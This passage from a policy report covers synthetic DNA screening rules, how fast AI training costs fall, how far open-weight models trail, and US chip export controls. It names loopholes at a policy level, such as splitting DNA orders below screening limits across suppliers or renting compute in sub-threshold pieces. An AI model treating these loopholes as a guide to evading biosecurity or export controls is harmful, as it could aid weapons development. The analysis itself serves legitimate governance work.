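A person planning an attack does not need a federal grant, so the policy can stop that person only if suppliers screen all their customers, which it does not require. Suppliers that serve both grantees and private buyers may well screen everyone, since they will have paid for the system anyway. NTI points out that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening and can charge less than suppliers that do. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that a quarter of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding.

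Specialists found other gaps within days. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang Fang, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, Esvelt welcomed the policy but noted that someone could still split an order into pieces shorter than the 50-nucleotide minimum and buy them from different companies. A supplier cannot see what its competitors sell, which is why the Harvard geneticist George Church proposed a clearinghouse for suspicious orders in 2004.

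Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University was concerned about the benchtop machines already in laboratories. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy these back or offer trade-ins but does not require it. She also observed that biologists have many ways to alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch. They can edit the genome of an organism they already hold, for example, and some dangerous organisms can be collected from nature. Screening closes the most convenient route for someone who has a sequence but no sample, the route that worried people in 2002, but leaves these older routes open.

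Drew Endy of Stanford considered the move from voluntary screening to verification real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money for all the work it now has to do quickly. The policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". The 2023 executive order on AI had also required NIST to write technical specifications for screening and the Department of Homeland Security to design stress tests, but neither agency had done so when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

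A smaller difficulty is that the public list of certified suppliers, which grantees need to know where they may shop, will also show everyone else which companies are not on it. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation. More than 80 percent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent should correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests, without making DNA expensive or slow to get for legitimate customers. Sentinel Bio also wants to keep attackers from easily telling which supplier might let an order through, and the list could make that harder.

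### Bills to cover every buyer

Two bills would extend screening to private customers. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, in January 2026. According to *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the think tank American Enterprise Institute (AEI), it would require every company that sells synthetic DNA to US customers to screen orders, backed by audits and adversarial testing. The Commerce Department would draw up the list of sequences of concern. The House bill, H.R. 10197, is also bipartisan. NTI wants Congress to merge the two and pass the result early in its next term, which begins in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse and have to be reintroduced.

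On June 3, 2026, researchers, security experts and former White House officials published an open letter calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping (GEN's *Open Letter* (2026)). The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) helped to organise the letter, and FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among the signatories. AI companies have an obvious interest in screening because it could stop someone from using a chatbot's answer to make a living virus, especially since another industry would have to carry it out. But leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed, and their support counts for more because their companies would have to do the work.

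Suppliers also have commercial reasons to want mandatory screening. Those that already screen lose business to rivals that don't, and one attack with mail-order DNA could ruin the market for all of them. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, support a mandate but warn that large suppliers can absorb the costs more easily than small ones and could shape the rules to suit themselves. Free screening software and public NIST standards would reduce that advantage.

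According to Epstein and colleagues, some scientists think screening is mostly for show because universities and funders already oversee the laboratories that use synthetic DNA. An older objection is that turning DNA into a working pathogen takes tacit knowledge that few people have. Both points lower the estimated risk, but the first doesn't apply to buyers outside those institutions, and the second gets weaker as kits and software improve. Screening is also cheap compared with most security measures, so it can be worthwhile even if it doesn't prevent many attacks.

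### Suppliers and information abroad

A US screening rule has influence abroad because Americans buy 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA, by Mehta and Hopkins's estimate. A foreign supplier that wants federally funded customers has to meet the American standard. China and India have no national screening policy, but BGI and Tsingke, two large Chinese suppliers, belong to the IGSC and have attested that they screen. Screening is weakest among smaller companies. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that outsiders can identify screening at only a small fraction of the more than 700 known suppliers worldwide. Some of the others may screen without advertising it.

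Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024 for suppliers, resellers, users and makers of benchtop machines. It recommends that suppliers have customers update their details every 18 months and keep records of sequences of concern for at least three years. The European Union would go further than the United States under a Biotech Act that the European Commission proposed in December 2025. The act would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU to screen orders, whoever the customer is, with fines of up to 5 percent of global annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027. A gene technology bill in New Zealand includes a similar requirement but has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms.

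Export controls also apply to DNA suppliers and sometimes hinder their work. The Commerce Department restricts exports of genetic material linked to listed pathogens, and the deemed-export rule can apply to a foreign colleague in an American laboratory. Mehta and Hopkins complain that these controls are based on lists of products, while suppliers screening orders have to weigh the risk of each one, so they must deal with two systems that do not fit together. They want governments to harmonise the two.

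Limits on information could do more damage than limits on material. Screening improves when people in different countries share test sequences, reports of flaws and the names of suspicious customers. The researchers who tested the four tools, for example, worked in the United States, Britain and Switzerland. Mistrust between the United States and China already discourages some of this sharing. Published sequences are generally outside the export rules, but an official might want to license an unpublished account of how a screening tool fails. A licence requirement could delay the warning to a foreign supplier with the same flaw, much as Google feared when governments tried to control intrusion software.

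A file of sequences that screening misses would help an attacker, so Wittmann and colleagues published their methods and results but withheld the sequences. Researchers who want them must apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a Geneva organisation that also distributes free screening software.

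## What is public about AI training, and how fast its cost falls

Anyone can download the genome of a dangerous virus, but most biologists have to buy the DNA. People training AI can also read some of what they need and have to buy the rest, though the public information has gaps because the leading companies have stopped publishing most of their methods.

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, across trillions of words of text, and the training software adjusts the model's weights after each batch to reduce its errors. Post-training then turns the model into a useful assistant. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Both stages require an architecture (the layout of the network), a training recipe,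 data, engineering skill, compute and money.

### How much outsiders can get

| Input | What outsiders can get in 2026 | What they can't easily get |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The basic design, and full details of many open-weight models | Recent changes inside the leading American companies |
| Training recipe | Long technical reports from open-weight developers | The leading companies' own recipes, above all for reinforcement learning |
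| Data | Archives of the web and a few complete training sets | Cleaned and licensed text, and large collections of practice problems |
| Engineering skill | Textbooks, free software and some accounts of what went wrong | Experience of running tens of thousands of chips together |
| Compute | Chips rented by the hour | The largest data centres |
| Money | A few million dollars, for many companies and some universities | Billions of dollars a year |

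Google researchers published the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all of today's language models, in 2017. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes a large part of past efficiency gains to this design, whose advantage over older networks grows as models get larger. The "Chinchilla" correction, published in 2022, improved efficiency further by changing how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more text.

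The most useful recent reports come from Chinese companies that release their weights. DeepSeek's December 2024 report on its V3 model explains how the company saved time by using only a fraction of the weights for each word and doing much of the arithmetic at low precision. The final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours, according to Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI. Meta had used about 31 million on its largest Llama model a few months earlier. DeepSeek put the cost of the run at under $6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments, so a newcomer would probably need more than that to repeat the work.

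Such reports usually give the amount of text and its broad make-up but not the text itself, partly because developers fear copyright suits. A few non-profit projects, such as Ai2's OLMo, have released everything, including their data, but their models are weaker. Data now matters more than the 2022 Chinchilla correction would suggest. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that recent models have trained on about 20 times more text per weight than the Chinchilla ratio.

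The leading American companies used to publish this sort of detail too. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but included almost none of this in its 2023 report on GPT-4. They attribute the change to commercial advantage and the danger of misuse, though commercial advantage alone would probably have been enough reason to withhold the details.

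Secrecy matters most in post-training. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, without explaining how it had trained the model. Four months later DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, with its weights and a paper describing the reinforcement learning used to train it. Even without knowing OpenAI's method, rivals could tell from o1 that such training was possible and roughly what it could achieve.

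Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives an idea of how much these later stages contribute. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower perplexity means better pretraining. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity before post-training, newer ones were still better, and they improved at about half the rate of the best open-weight models overall (52 percent, with a range of 35 to 75). About half of the progress therefore seems to come from something other than better pretraining. Ivanov isn't sure that the same holds for the leading companies' models.

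Some of the skill needed to train AI models never gets into a report. When a run uses thousands of chips, hardware can fail partway through, and the run can go wrong for reasons nobody can immediately identify. Competitors highly value people who have dealt with these problems before. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some researchers at rival companies more than $100 million to move. Pilz and colleagues thought in 2023 that efficiency gains already spread mainly through employees changing jobs.

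Anthropic is a strong example of this. Its founders left OpenAI, where several of them had worked on GPT-3, and the new company released its first Claude model on the day in March 2023 that OpenAI released GPT-4. The law does little to slow such moves. California, home to most of the leading companies, does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. A company can sue over stolen files, and in 2024 prosecutors charged a Google engineer with taking hundreds of them, but an engineer can remember which approaches failed without taking any files.

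Published research can teach a newcomer how to train a model, but it can't supply the compute or money. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Much of that presumably goes on serving customers, but spending on this scale still means that few organisations could copy the company's latest models, even with complete instructions.

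### How fast the cost of a given capability falls

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by asking how much compute it takes to train a model to a fixed level of ability, and how quickly that amount shrinks. The hard part is finding a fixed level, because any one benchmark (a standard test for AI models) soon becomes too easy. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale:

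score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. Ho and colleagues then related capability to F, the number of operations used in training:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is how much capability a developer gains from more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, since models in one family share a recipe and differ mainly in size. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of

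e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6 per year

This figure is very uncertain. Each family had only four models, and the result depends heavily on which family k comes from. Llama 2 gives a factor of about 4, and Llama 3.1 gives about 20. Ho and colleagues put the full range at 1 to 50. They also assume that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large training runs, which they did not have the data to test.

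Other estimates are both lower and higher. Earlier work, which covered only pretraining from 2012 to 2023, found a factor of about 3. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a non-profit that warns of the dangers of advanced AI, estimates 16 to 60 for 2023 to 2025. It follows the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute so far, and it includes post-training. This measure is more relevant to a regulator, because a group that is catching up can start from the known method that needs the least compute. But it may overstate the progress in methods, since a model that learned from a stronger model's outputs, or that its developer tuned to the benchmarks, will seem to have needed less compute for its capability than it really did.

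*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest price of using a finished model to reach given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025 it cost 30 cents a question to score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science, and under 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at a rate of 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors arrive, so part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins rather than better methods.

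*The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower fall, of 5- to 10-fold a year, and attributed a factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms. Cheaper hardware also contributes. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year since 2023.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, is the most sceptical. Zhu used about 21,000 posted prices for some 3,200 models to build a quality-adjusted index like those statistical agencies use for computers. Adjusted prices roughly halved each year, falling by 0.73 log points. The price per completed task did not fall, because newer models produce far more text while reasoning. The result also depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data moved the index by 0.49 log points a year, though it hardly changed the ranking of the models.

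The two results are compatible because Zhu measures what a typical buyer pays, while Roodman and Bye measure what the most economical buyer could pay. Someone who wants only one dangerous capability is closer to the most economical buyer. But breaking into a computer network takes many steps, so Zhu's price per task is a reason not to apply the 13-fold figure to long jobs.

### How far open-weight models trail

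Most people who want a capability can wait for someone to release a model that has it instead of training one themselves. Researchers estimate the wait by measuring how long ago the best closed model first matched the score of today's best open-weight model.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed by about three months. In May 2026 it reported an average lag of four months since January, on an index that combines many benchmarks using the method of Ho and colleagues. Stanford HAI (2026), which publishes a yearly report on AI, likewise found that the gap had nearly closed in 2024 and then reopened.

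The gap is wider for hacking, which matters more for safety. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August that the UK's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months. Epoch AI published the latest estimate, six to seven months, on October 16. Epoch AI also found a lag of about seven months on a test of whether models can tell from photographs how far someone has got with assembling IKEA furniture. Few developers are likely to have trained for that test, so the four-month average may slightly understate how far open-weight models lag.

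A developer that publishes its own results can also choose the tests. When the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published scores on 35 benchmarks. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, then about five weeks old, on 12 of them, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a post in a personal newsletter (scaling01, 2026). Someone could have picked results from the same announcement to argue either that the gap had vanished or that it was large.

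All these comparisons leave out models that companies keep for their own use, so the true lag behind the frontier is longer. Kimi K3, the best open-weight model, has 2.8 trillion weights and needs a rack of expensive chips, so most people can't run it at home. But Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best models small enough for a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

The supply of these models depends heavily on a few Chinese companies. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of a year's downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*. If those companies stopped releasing weights, the lag would grow quickly.

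### Wider access and a moving frontier

Falling costs help the largest developers as well as the smallest. Pilz and colleagues describe this with a short model in which performance depends on what a developer spends on training:

performance = f_a(f_h(spending))

The function f_h converts dollars into operations and improves as chips get cheaper. The function f_a converts operations into performance and improves as algorithms get better. When either improves, a given level of performance costs less (the access effect) and a given amount of spending buys better performance (the performance effect). As an example of the access effect, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

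Suppose a large company, a medium-sized one and an individual each spend the same amount every year. The large company reaches any new capability first, then the medium-sized one, then the individual, but by then the large company has more advanced capabilities. The large company will also be the first to find dangerous capabilities. Pilz and colleagues conclude that oversight of the biggest spenders can deal with the most severe risks "at least for a time", and that governments should prepare before others catch up.

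As they acknowledge, their model doesn't account for the largest developers' rising spending or the discoveries those developers don't share, both of which widen the leaders' advantage. But if a task has a performance ceiling, the leaders stop improving and everyone else catches up, as happened with software that reads handwritten digits.

Whether the leading companies stay ahead matters a great deal to their investors and to defenders who can use the better models, but it matters less for a capability that is dangerous in itself. A model that can guide someone through making a pathogen can still do so after the leading companies have built a better one.

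### A simple model of delay

The access effect makes it possible to estimate how long a cost barrier lasts. Suppose that training a model with some capability costs C today and that the cost falls by a factor g each year. After t years it costs C / g^t. A group with a budget of B can afford it when that equals B, which gives

t = ln(C / B) / ln(g)

If C is $100 million, B is $1 million and g is 6, the wait is ln(100) / ln(6) = 4.61 / 1.79, or about 2.6 years.

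If a government makes compute m times more expensive for that group, for example by forcing it to buy smuggled chips, the group must wait an extra ln(m) / ln(g) years. A tenfold price rise adds 2.30 / 1.79, or about 1.3 years. This expression doesn't include C or B, so the control delays a fairly rich group and a poor one equally, provided neither could already afford the training run. The delay is shorter when efficiency improves faster.

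| Yearly fall in cost (g) | Basis | Wait with a budget of C/100 | Extra wait if compute costs ten times more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Older estimate, pretraining only | 4.2 years | 2.1 years |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 9 | The same, with cheaper chips | 2.1 years | 1.0 years |
| 16 | MIRI, low end | 1.7 years | 0.8 years |
| 60 | MIRI, high end | 1.1 years | 0.6 years |

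These estimates depend most on the assumption that the group learns of the efficiency gains. If it hears about every gain a year late, its wait grows by exactly a year. If some gains never reach it, the delay can be longer. Suppose the leaders' efficiency improves sixfold a year, but only enough gets out for the group's to improve threefold. Its wait would grow from 2.6 years to 4.2, a longer delay than the tenfold price rise would cause. With both the slower improvement and the price rise, it would wait 6.3 years, so secrecy and compute controls together add more delay than the sum of their separate effects.

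The calculation also treats C as the whole cost, though a group must also pay for staff, data and failed attempts. It assumes a fixed budget, but a group that doubled its spending every year would wait about 1.9 years instead of 2.6. It applies the same g to every group, which is probably too generous to small ones. According to Epoch AI, the transformer saves a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale, while some improvements of this type do nothing for a small training run or make it worse. A group with $1 million may therefore be unable to use discoveries that companies made with $1 billion.

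The weakest assumption in practice is that the group has to train the model itself. Open-weight models are six or seven months behind in hacking, so a group with $1 million would wait for one and spend its money on running it. It might also shorten the work by training on a stronger model's answers. The formula is most useful for capabilities that nobody has released, and for estimating the most time a compute control could add.

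### Whether methods can stay secret

The case for trying to keep methods secret is stronger for AI than it was for encryption, because the value of some AI methods becomes clear only in training runs that few companies can afford. Those companies already want secrecy for their own reasons, so a government would not have to force it on them. Because publication generally ends export control, the decision to publish is the last point at which anyone can hold a method back.

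The evidence so far suggests that secrecy delays the spread of methods but seldom prevents it. A competitor published a workable alternative to OpenAI's reasoning recipe after about four months, whereas differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for sixteen years. Thousands of researchers are looking for better training methods and often change employers, and several Chinese companies publish much of what they find. An American secrecy rule would not bind those companies, so small groups would keep learning from them.

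Secrecy could become more effective if AI systems take over most of the research, since fewer people would need to know each result. Pilz and colleagues mention that leaders could also use their own models to improve their chips and algorithms, and so extend their lead. The 2024 figure of four months could therefore change.

Secrecy already limits outside research. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the details might help its competitors move faster. METR could publish its overall conclusions and list in general terms what was missing. This arrangement is sensible and much better than no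 access, but other researchers have to trust METR because they can't check its reasoning.

Secrecy also slows the correction of mistakes. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper corrected advice from a 2020 OpenAI paper, which was possible because both companies published. If each company had kept its findings private, some would have wasted compute for longer. That may be good for safety, since the aim was to slow progress. But secrecy would also hide mistakes in how companies make their models safe, and a delay in fixing those has no benefit.

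Companies can reduce this conflict by publishing how capable their models are without publishing how they built them. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's perplexity figures going back to GPT-3.5 and proposed that developers agree on common limits based partly on that measure. He accepted that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 with his company's curve and noted that labs rarely share such data (Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Rivals can use these curves to see how far behind they are, but they would still have to work out the training methods themselves.

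## Compute: chips, data centres and training thresholds

A company with complete training instructions still needs chips to run them on, and reading about a chip isn't enough to make one. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for governing AI through its hardware. It argues that data, algorithms and trained models are hard to control because they are easy to share. Compute has the three properties that Ansari lists: outsiders can detect it, suppliers can withhold it and anyone can measure it. A handful of companies also dominate several steps of its supply chain. Outsiders can detect a large training run because it needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of electricity.

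Sastry and colleagues devote an appendix to comparing compute with uranium. The analogy is weakest in how the two change over time. A kilogram of plutonium is as useful to a bomb-maker today as it was in 1960, but chips improve every year and better algorithms get more from each one. The stock of computing power is also growing fast. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

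Sastry and colleagues concede that compute governance does little about specialised models that are dangerous but need little compute to train. They also worry that it could expose private data and trade secrets, and concentrate power in whoever runs it. Their main safeguard is to apply the rules only to industrial-scale computing.

### From lithography machines to rented chips

| Stage | Main suppliers | What a government can do there |
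|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML for the most advanced type | License each machine and its servicing |
| Chip factories | TSMC, followed by Samsung and Intel | Make factories check whose designs they are producing |
| Fast memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | License exports |
| Finished chips | Nvidia, AMD and Google, with Huawei in China | License sales by destination and buyer |
| Data centres | A few very large operators and many small ones | Count chips, inspect buildings and attach conditions to licences |
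| Rented computing | Cloud companies and resellers | Require identity checks and records |

Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes machines that use it. Each one is about the size of a bus, costs well over $100 million and needs ASML's engineers to keep it working. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to sell one to China. ASML's monopoly is the tightest chokepoint in AI, and probably tighter than anything in the nuclear supply chain. But Chinese factories own many older machines and can use them to print fairly advanced chips by exposing the same layer several times, at a higher cost and with more defects.

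TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the world's leading AI chips. The United States can regulate it because American export law covers foreign-made chips whose production depends on American tools or software. But a chipmaker may not know who will use a chip. In 2024 analysts took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a die (the piece of silicon that carries the circuits) made by TSMC, which was not allowed to supply Huawei. The order seems to have come through another Chinese chip designer, which denied any dealings with Huawei. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now requires chipmakers to presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise.

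Control gets harder once the chips leave the factory, because there are millions of them, a server with eight fits on a pallet, and each chip sells for tens of thousands of dollars. A data centre is easier to find because it can't move and needs a large power supply, but its customers may be anywhere. A cloud company that rents out chips by the hour is like a DNA supplier, since it knows who is paying, how many chips they use and for how long. The Dutch government can stop a Chinese factory from getting the best chipmaking machines, but this affects chips for hospitals as well as weapons. A cloud company is more likely to be able to tell these customers apart.

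### The gap in the chip rules

On October 7, 2022, the US government restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia responded by designing versions for China with slower connections between chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the restrictions, including to one of these chips, the H800, but DeepSeek still had enough H800s to train its V3 model in 2024.

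Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company with its headquarters in China, even if the chips go to its office in another country. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), restated this requirement in May. But a Chinese company could rent chips instead of buying them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley Rein, traces this gap to an advisory opinion of January 2009, in which BIS concluded that providing computing power over a network was not an export. BIS repeated this view in 2014. A data centre operator in Malaysia could therefore lawfully buy restricted chips and rent them to a developer in Beijing that could not have bought them.

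In January 2025, the Biden administration tried to regulate the global chip supply with the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, and replaced it 18 months later.

Smugglers supplied buyers who wanted the chips themselves. In December 2025 federal prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, partly by putting a fake brand on them. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. That is far more uncertainty than nuclear inspectors would accept, since they worry about as little as 8 kg of plutonium.

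The government finally acted over Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that was once one of Nvidia's bigger customers. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that a Megaspeed executive helped arrange $12 billion of deals with Nvidia. US investigators have spent more than a year examining whether Megaspeed channelled chips to China, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Justice Department has opened a criminal inquiry, and Nvidia says it stopped selling to the company in June 2025.

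On November 23, 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its Entity List. American suppliers now need a licence to sell them anything covered by the export rules, and officials will normally refuse it. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion, but Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS did not say any had happened. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

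The delay is as worrying as the alleged diversion. Stanciuc reports that four departments had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months, but the Commerce Department makes the final decision. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, an analysis of where the controls may go next, cites reports that Commerce had paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. Commerce is also responsible for promoting American exports, and Nvidia is the largest American chip exporter. An artifact such as a chip may be easy to control in principle, but controlling it still depends on officials being willing to give up sales.

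### The rule of November 2026

The new rule took effect on November 19. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it and directed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to issue it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Anyone exporting or passing on an advanced chip needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to a subsidiary of such a company. The rule does not redefine renting out computing power as an export.

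Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that the condition still applies if an operator buys chips for local customers and later uses them to serve Chinese companies. It also covers American chips inside foreign-made servers. Data centres that already provide significant computing to such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, or they may be unable to buy more chips.

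"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that researchers use as a unit of AI computing power, does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit values:

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 per chip

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

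A cluster of 760 H100s is small for a commercial data centre but useful to a developer. DeepSeek's final training run for V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which do arithmetic as fast as H100s, so 760 H100s could repeat it in about five months.

The limit applies to each data centre, or to a group of linked ones that work as a unit. A Chinese company might therefore rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected providers, much as someone could split a DNA order between suppliers. Training one large model this way would be difficult, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Splitting the rental would work much better for running finished models or many small experiments.

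The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Secretary sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The requirement therefore falls mainly on local companies, including those with no Chinese customers, and gives their American cloud competitors an advantage.

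### Sales to China and China's own chips

The United States has also been letting China buy some of the chips it restricts elsewhere. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese buyers. The H200 computes as fast as an H100 and has more and faster memory. It is more than six times as fast as the H20, the best chip Nvidia could previously sell in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced the presumption that officials would refuse licences for such sales with a case-by-case review.

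Under the conditions in the Federal Register text, shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers receive of the same chip, exports must not use factory capacity that American orders need, and the Chinese buyer must screen remote users. The first two conditions protect American buyers from shortages, but half of American sales could still be a very large number of chips. It is hard to see a consistent principle in a policy under which the US government will consider sales of H200s to a company in China but requires a licence before a data centre in Thailand can rent 800 of them to the same company.

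A licence from Washington does not guarantee a sale, because Beijing is trying to do without American chips in order to become self-reliant, according to Rhodium Group. Its success depends on Chinese factories, which lack the best lithography machines. In June 2025 the head of BIS told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, when Nvidia was making millions. Huawei had also stockpiled TSMC-made dies, perhaps more than two million, so counts of finished Huawei chips overstate what Chinese factories could produce. Fast memory is another bottleneck. These estimates are the best available, but they come from American officials and analysts outside China, and Chinese output has probably grown since.

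Given this uncertainty, Rhodium Group models a weak and a strong expansion of Chinese production under two American policies. Under the first, Washington lets Chinese companies rent computing power through large American cloud companies. Under the second, it strictly enforces the controls on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licences. The figures are the ratio of the computing power installed in the United States to all that is available to Chinese companies.

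| US policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030, weak Chinese production | Gap in 2030, strong Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent to China through American companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

### Whether the controls slowed China

Supporters of strict controls, among them Anthropic, think AI may soon build its own successors with little human help. If so, a lead of a few months could be decisive, and the United States could risk slowing its own development for safety only if China slowed as well. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the best-known opponent, thinks progress will be more gradual and that tighter controls would push China towards self-reliance when it could otherwise remain dependent on American chips. Both companies have a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic competes with the companies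 that want them.

The controls have very probably left Chinese companies with less compute than they would otherwise have bought. In 2024, DeepSeek's founder said his company's main problem was chip restrictions, not money. Chinese companies would also have little reason to use smugglers or distant data centres if domestic chips were just as good.

It is less clear how much this slowed their models. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trail the leaders by about four months on general benchmarks, a small lag for a compute gap of six or seven times. Scarcity gave DeepSeek a reason to economise, and it published many of the methods it used. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement would widen the 2027 compute gap from six times to 12. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer with half the compute needs ln(2) / ln(6) years, or nearly five months, to make up the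 difference through better methods alone.

Huang's claim about substitutes is partly right. Beijing set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the main controls, so it already wanted self-reliance. But the controls gave Huawei customers that would otherwise have preferred Nvidia, and large orders help a manufacturer improve.

In Rhodium Group's table, if Chinese production is weak regardless of US policy, strict enforcement leaves a 17-fold gap in 2030 instead of a fivefold one. If strict enforcement itself makes Chinese production strong, both policies leave a fivefold gap in 2030. Strict enforcement still gives a much larger lead in 2027 in that case, so the argument for it depends mostly on whether the next two or three years matter more than the following ones. Without extreme ultraviolet machines, Chinese factories may also struggle to expand however many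 orders they have, which makes Huang's argument stronger against controls on chips than against controls on the machines that make them.

### Training thresholds

Some laws use training compute to decide which models create legal duties for their developers, without restricting who may have chips. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

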